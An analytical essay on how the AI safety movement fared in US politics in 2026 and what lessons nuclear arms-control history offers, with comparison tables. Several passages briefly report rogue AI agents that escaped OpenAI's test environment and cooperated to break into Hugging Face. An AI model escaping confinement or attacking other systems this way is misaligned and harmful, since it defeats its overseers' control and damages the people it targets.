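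*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes a September campaign against the movement by several officials, not only Michael. It included a Pentagon post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". In a Politico poll at about that time, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The attacks failed to reassure people, but Coxon's resignation and the news about rogue agents came in the same weeks, so the worry cannot be attributed to the attacks.

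The force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to recommend what the government should do. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force asked the president's science advisers to study AI's risks, including the control of models. Michael would also build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches and other incidents. The force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

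An administration that openly despised the network was now setting up incident reporting, which had been one of the network's main requests for years. The July attack is enough to explain why, since any government would want to hear quickly about the next one. The network had made the idea familiar and tried it out in state laws, but it got what it wanted here mostly because of events.

The force also hoped to prevent legislation. In November Michael promised to publish a list of the laws that already applied to AI developers. He said that if the public did not trust the companies, the result would be "535 legislators writing a piece of regulation that could kill the industry" (The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). The Justice Department announced its own task force the next day. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s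 New Super Intelligence Task Force*, its purposes include prosecuting the misuse of AI, protecting American technology from foreign theft and misuse, and advising on laws that avoid "burdensome regulation".

### Proposals before the new Congress

Several bills that members of Congress were promoting after the November elections went well beyond the state laws. Crowell & Moring report that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent danger of catastrophe. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who had opposed SB 1047, planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards were in place. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted his Kill Switch Act passed before the old Congress ended.

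People outside the network had also taken up its proposals. Lau and colleagues describe a plan from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, that would require incident reports, let the government halt models that pose catastrophic risks, and set liability rules. The new House caucus on AI safety intended to investigate incidents itself, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. Legislators with their own sources may depend less on METR and Apollo.

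Export controls made progress for a reason unrelated to AI safety. In late October the *New York Times* reported that American officials suspected a former executive at one of Nvidia's large customers of working for Chinese intelligence. By the end of November the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. The network had argued for tighter controls for years and had lost to Huang in 2025, but much of the new support came from the spy scandal.

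An attack by hundreds of agents would have worried Congress under any circumstances, but without the AI safety network Congress would have had fewer draft bills, state laws and trained investigators to turn to. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at an effective altruism conference that autumn, overstated the influence of the movement's pioneers when he told AFP that without them "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously" (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). The United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI on December 2, when Keith reported on a debate in Washington about state and federal rules.

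## Competing lessons drawn from the nuclear cases

People who worry about AI have been studying the atomic scientists for more than a decade, mostly to find out what to do differently. They disagree about what went wrong. Different writers say the scientists should have sought power for themselves, kept fewer secrets, prepared for a brief opportunity, organised better as experts or relied on the public.

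### Access and the power to decide

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis draw the bleakest lesson from their study of the Manhattan Project scientists. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, quotes their conclusion that "in order to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision-maker". Officials may ignore even experts who have prestige, access, relevant knowledge and good arguments. Their best example is Niels Bohr. Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed with him about approaching the Soviet Union, then sided with Churchill a month later.

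Lerangis tells Szilard's story at more length in Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021). In the 1920s Szilard planned a "Bund", a society of gifted and selfless young people who would take key posts and guide public opinion. He was used to physics, where a newcomer with a good argument could win over the leading people directly, but Washington didn't work like that. When he proposed that scientists advise the cabinet on the bomb, James Byrnes held his "desire to participate in policymaking" against him.

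The defeat of the May–Johnson bill is hard to fit into this account, because the scientists who stopped it held no office. One lucky victory doesn't refute a claim about what works reliably, but Lerangis himself describes another case that is hard to fit. In 1940 Vannevar Bush, who ran a research institute in Washington, wanted a new body to direct wartime science. He could not order this himself, so he lined up supporters in the military, Congress and the White House before he saw Roosevelt, who approved the plan in less than ten minutes. Lerangis thinks Bush succeeded because he understood the government, had people ready to staff the organisation, and generally left policy to the politicians and generals.

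Langosco accepts only a weaker version of the lesson, that experts need to understand the institutions they hope to influence. This version fits the cases better. Holding a post doesn't guarantee influence, as Gerard Smith found when Kissinger negotiated behind his back. Some people in AI have followed the stronger version by founding companies. Dario Amodei can delay the training of Anthropic's next model but not anyone else's, which is why he wrote two essays asking governments and competitors to act.

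### Early warnings and secrecy

People often cite Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and acted in time. Katja Grace checked this story in a 72-page study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her main findings. Szilard correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. He secretly patented the idea in 1934, but the patent neither kept the idea hidden nor interested the military.

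Szilard had more success in persuading other physicists to withhold their results. This secrecy largely ended when Frédéric Joliot-Curie insisted on publishing a paper about the neutrons that fission releases, and several governments then started nuclear weapons programmes. Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project a little, though it fell far behind for other reasons. His letter to Roosevelt, signed by Einstein, led to a government committee that achieved little. According to Palladium, the committee approved $6,000 for research and took months to hand it out. The American project sped up only in 1941, after a British report that a bomb was feasible. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the peace researcher Sophia Hatz sums up Grace's verdict as "at best limited or ambiguous success".

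Joliot-Curie's decision to publish is the best evidence for Grace's caution, since one respected scientist could undo an agreement among the rest. The 1963 test ban is the best evidence that early work can be useful, because the arms control agency had a draft ready when a treaty became possible, though preparing a proposal is much easier than suppressing a discovery.

Warnings may also speed up what they are meant to prevent. In January 2025 Ben Landau-Taylor argued in Palladium that campaigners who want to slow AI down had so far only accelerated it. Szilard's letter looks like a weak precedent for this, because the committee it produced did little.

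Secrecy creates other problems. The philosopher Toby Ord has studied how Soviet spies got information out of Los Alamos despite its security. Hatz reports that he concludes AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build very powerful systems, because their ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy led the American government to make bad decisions. General Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and the secrecy rules kept better-informed people from arguing with him. In January 1946 military planners drew up a war plan that required 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year.

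The private talks on missile defence, by contrast, suggest that privacy helps people negotiate, since the talks let Soviet scientists change their minds without embarrassment. Zaidi and Dafoe concede that secrecy sometimes lets governments make friendly offers that their own voters would punish, and cite Nixon's approach to China. Privacy does more harm when it keeps facts from the people who have to judge a danger, as it did with Groves's estimates and might with an AI company's unpublished test results.

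### Brief support and mass movements

Zaidi and Dafoe also found that governments may seriously consider radical plans after a great shock, but that their support can be brief and cynical. The Baruch Plan is their main case. Some American officials backed international control because it was popular, and expected to blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. Byrnes set up the committee behind the Acheson–Lilienthal report partly to keep atomic policy inside his own department. Secretary of War Stimson made his strongest appeal for an agreement with Moscow just before he retired, and Zaidi and Dafoe therefore advise looking for allies among officials who are about to leave.

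The ABM Treaty is the strongest evidence against Zaidi and Dafoe's account. Support for it grew over eight years and the treaty lasted for thirty, perhaps because it required much less than Baruch's proposal. Zaidi and Dafoe admit that they are generalising from a single episode. They also think that international control would have failed whatever its supporters did, which makes the episode a poor test of those supporters' tactics.

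They advise experts to seek public support, but their own evidence shows how confused public opinion can be. In September 1945, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries, while 90% thought the United States could not keep it for long.

Groups such as PauseAI want to go further and build a mass movement. They argue that anything experts win through friendly officials can disappear when those officials leave, as Biden's order on AI did. Politicians would find it harder to drop a policy that many voters cared about, and a movement could offset some of the influence of the industry's money. The end of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had few defenders by 1996, fits this argument.

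The protests against Sentinel are the movement's best example, because residents helped to stop a system that Johnson's science advisers could not. But Nixon satisfied the residents by moving the missiles. A politician could similarly satisfy voters who dislike data centres by making developers pay for new power stations, which would not affect the safety of AI models.

The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s is the strongest evidence against relying on a movement. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed in 1980 that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. As many as a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983. Neither government adopted the freeze, and Reagan won 49 states in 1984. The campaign may still have had some effect. Reagan began saying publicly in April 1982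 that a nuclear war could not be won, and in 1987 he signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles. But Gorbachev's rise to power explains that treaty at least as well as the marches do.

### Expert communities and Belfield's forecast

Matthijs Maas is more hopeful about experts. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence* (2019), he argues that organised epistemic communities can effectively "catalyze" arms control, and that established rules can slow the spread of a weapon. Adler's account of the ABM Treaty is the obvious support. But *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that the Nixon administration negotiated the treaty for several purposes, so the experts' theory was only part of the reason. James Cameron, a historian of American missile defence, writes that the 1972 agreements fitted Thomas Schelling's ideas well. By 1985, however, Schelling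 was complaining that arms control had "gone off the tracks".

SALT II is the hardest case for Maas's argument, because the arms controllers had a sympathetic president and a signed treaty but still could not overcome a rival network. Expert networks can also act as catalysts only when governments have some reason to want an agreement, as the American and Soviet governments already did in 1972.

Maas doubted whether experts on military AI were united enough to repeat what the arms controllers had done. The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield noted this doubt in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) but was more optimistic. The community he described was larger than the AI safety network. It included engineers, academics and campaigners against autonomous weapons, and had just won some notable victories. In 2018, for example, 3,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon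 contract, and Google decided not to renew it.

Belfield used Cross's conditions to judge whether such successes would continue over the next few years.

| Cross's condition | What Belfield expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | AI would stay complex and prominent, though the sense of crisis might fade | ChatGPT in 2022 and the rogue agents of 2026 made the sense of crisis stronger |
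| Political opportunity | Access to top officials would continue | Access grew in 2023, mostly ended in Washington in January 2025 and returned in 2026 |
| Phase of policymaking | The terms of debate would harden and the issue might become more political, but new abilities would raise new problems | Both happened, with super PACs on one side and new bills after each surprise |
| Coalition building | It was unclear whether the community would stay united | It split over licensing, open models and whether to halt development |
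| Coherence of the policy field | Better data would become available | Testing groups now measure many abilities, but nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe |

Belfield concluded that the window of influence might be shrinking but was "unlikely to close". This was roughly right. The window nearly closed in Washington in 2025, while California, New York and the European Union kept working on rules. He also identified the main reason it reopened, which was that AI kept gaining abilities officials had not prepared for. But he gave no dates or probabilities, so only a complete collapse of influence would have proved him wrong. His biggest mistake was to expect steady access. He did not consider that a new president might turn against the whole subject, or that investors would spend tens of millions of dollars on the other side.

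He was right to be unsure about military work. He had warned that people who wanted to cooperate with the armed forces might be more united than their opponents, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. He also thought that companies would have to listen to their employees because skilled people were scarce. There is some evidence for this from the 2026 elections, when Leading the Future lost a large gift because OpenAI's staff protested.

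### Where the comparison fails

All these lessons assume that nuclear weapons and AI are alike enough to compare. Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to advise on AI, covering the early development of the technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics object that the two technologies are too different, but Hatz answers that most of these works don't depend on a close likeness. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe how states might compete over AI. Others explain why a nuclear institution would fail if governments copied it for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, has had trouble enforcing its rules even though it inspects physical materials. Radical plans such as the Baruch Plan also make it easier to discuss bold ideas today.

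This is a reasonable defence, but her method favours it. She included only works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and scholars who consider the comparison useless rarely write such works. Ord (2022) claims less for the history of the bomb, comparing it to another traveller's account of "a nearby land", which offers useful hints but not a map.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
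|---|---|---|
| Who owns the technology | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Visible proof of harm | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, then fallout from tests | Break-ins by AI agents and other limited incidents, but no catastrophe |
| Agreement among experts | Nearly all agreed on what a bomb could do, but not on policy | They disagree on whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all |
| Commercial money | Contractors sold weapons to governments | Companies sell AI to businesses and the public, and investors expect large profits |
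| Ease of verification | Instruments can detect tests, and satellites can count missile silos | Software is easy to copy and hide, though large stocks of chips are easier to find |
| Speed of change | New weapons took years to develop and deploy | Companies release new models every few months |

Private ownership and commercial money probably hurt the AI safety network most. The arms controllers mainly had to persuade governments, which could cancel a weapon by refusing to pay for it. AI companies have customers besides governments, and their investors can spend heavily against politicians who want to regulate them. But private ownership has one advantage for critics. The American government pushed Oppenheimer out of nuclear policy by taking away his security clearance, whereas an AI researcher who leaves a company can still test any publicly available model. State legislatures can also act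 when Congress doesn't.

The AI safety network also lacks visible proof of the danger it warns about. A commenter on Langosco's post suspects that without Hiroshima, people might never have developed a strong aversion to nuclear weapons. The incidents of 2026 helped the network, but anyone who doubts the larger danger can point out that nobody died. Disagreement among experts makes this weakness worse. Physicists in 1946 would all have told a senator that one bomb could destroy a city, but a senator who asks computer scientists whether AI could kill everyone will hear several answers and can choose the most convenient.

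Verification is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, which makes treaties less likely. The researcher Mauricio Baker argues, in a study included in Hatz's review, that inspectors could verify compliance if they concentrated on advanced chips and governments developed the methods in advance. Chip controls have a gap with no real nuclear parallel, because someone who obtains a trained model can copy it and run it without repeating the training.

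Rapid AI development makes rules go out of date quickly, but it also keeps presenting officials with problems they don't understand, which gives experts repeated chances to be useful. As Zaidi and Dafoe point out, more nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back, so arms controllers could tell both superpowers that they already had enough. The AI safety network lacks this argument because nobody has identified a similar point for AI, and each government can therefore believe that the next model will bring a decisive advantage.

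### AI as an ordinary technology

Some critics reject the nuclear comparison altogether. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this case in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because businesses and other institutions adapted slowly. They think people can keep AI under control by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and computer security. In their view, policies meant to stop AI from spreading would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies. They want governments to make society better able to withstand accidents and misuse instead.

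CNAS's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also likens AI to electricity and the combustion engine, and says this makes it hard to control. That is a serious objection to any plan for controlling AI in general, but a weaker one to laws like SB 53, which place their main duties on a few large developers and leave most uses of AI alone.

The attack on Hugging Face fits either view. Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters can call it a failure of ordinary computer security, since OpenAI's test environment did not confine the agents. But unlike electric motors, the agents worked together to break into another company, and much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue their own goals.

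If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, the network could learn more from engineers than from physicists. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state issued detailed boiler rules within a few years, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code that many states and cities later wrote into law. The society's engineers have revised it ever since, and inspectors and manufacturers still rely on it. The engineers had some advantages that AI safety researchers lack. Everyone could see what had gone wrong in Brockton, and insurers already wanted safer boilers because they paid for the damage from explosions.
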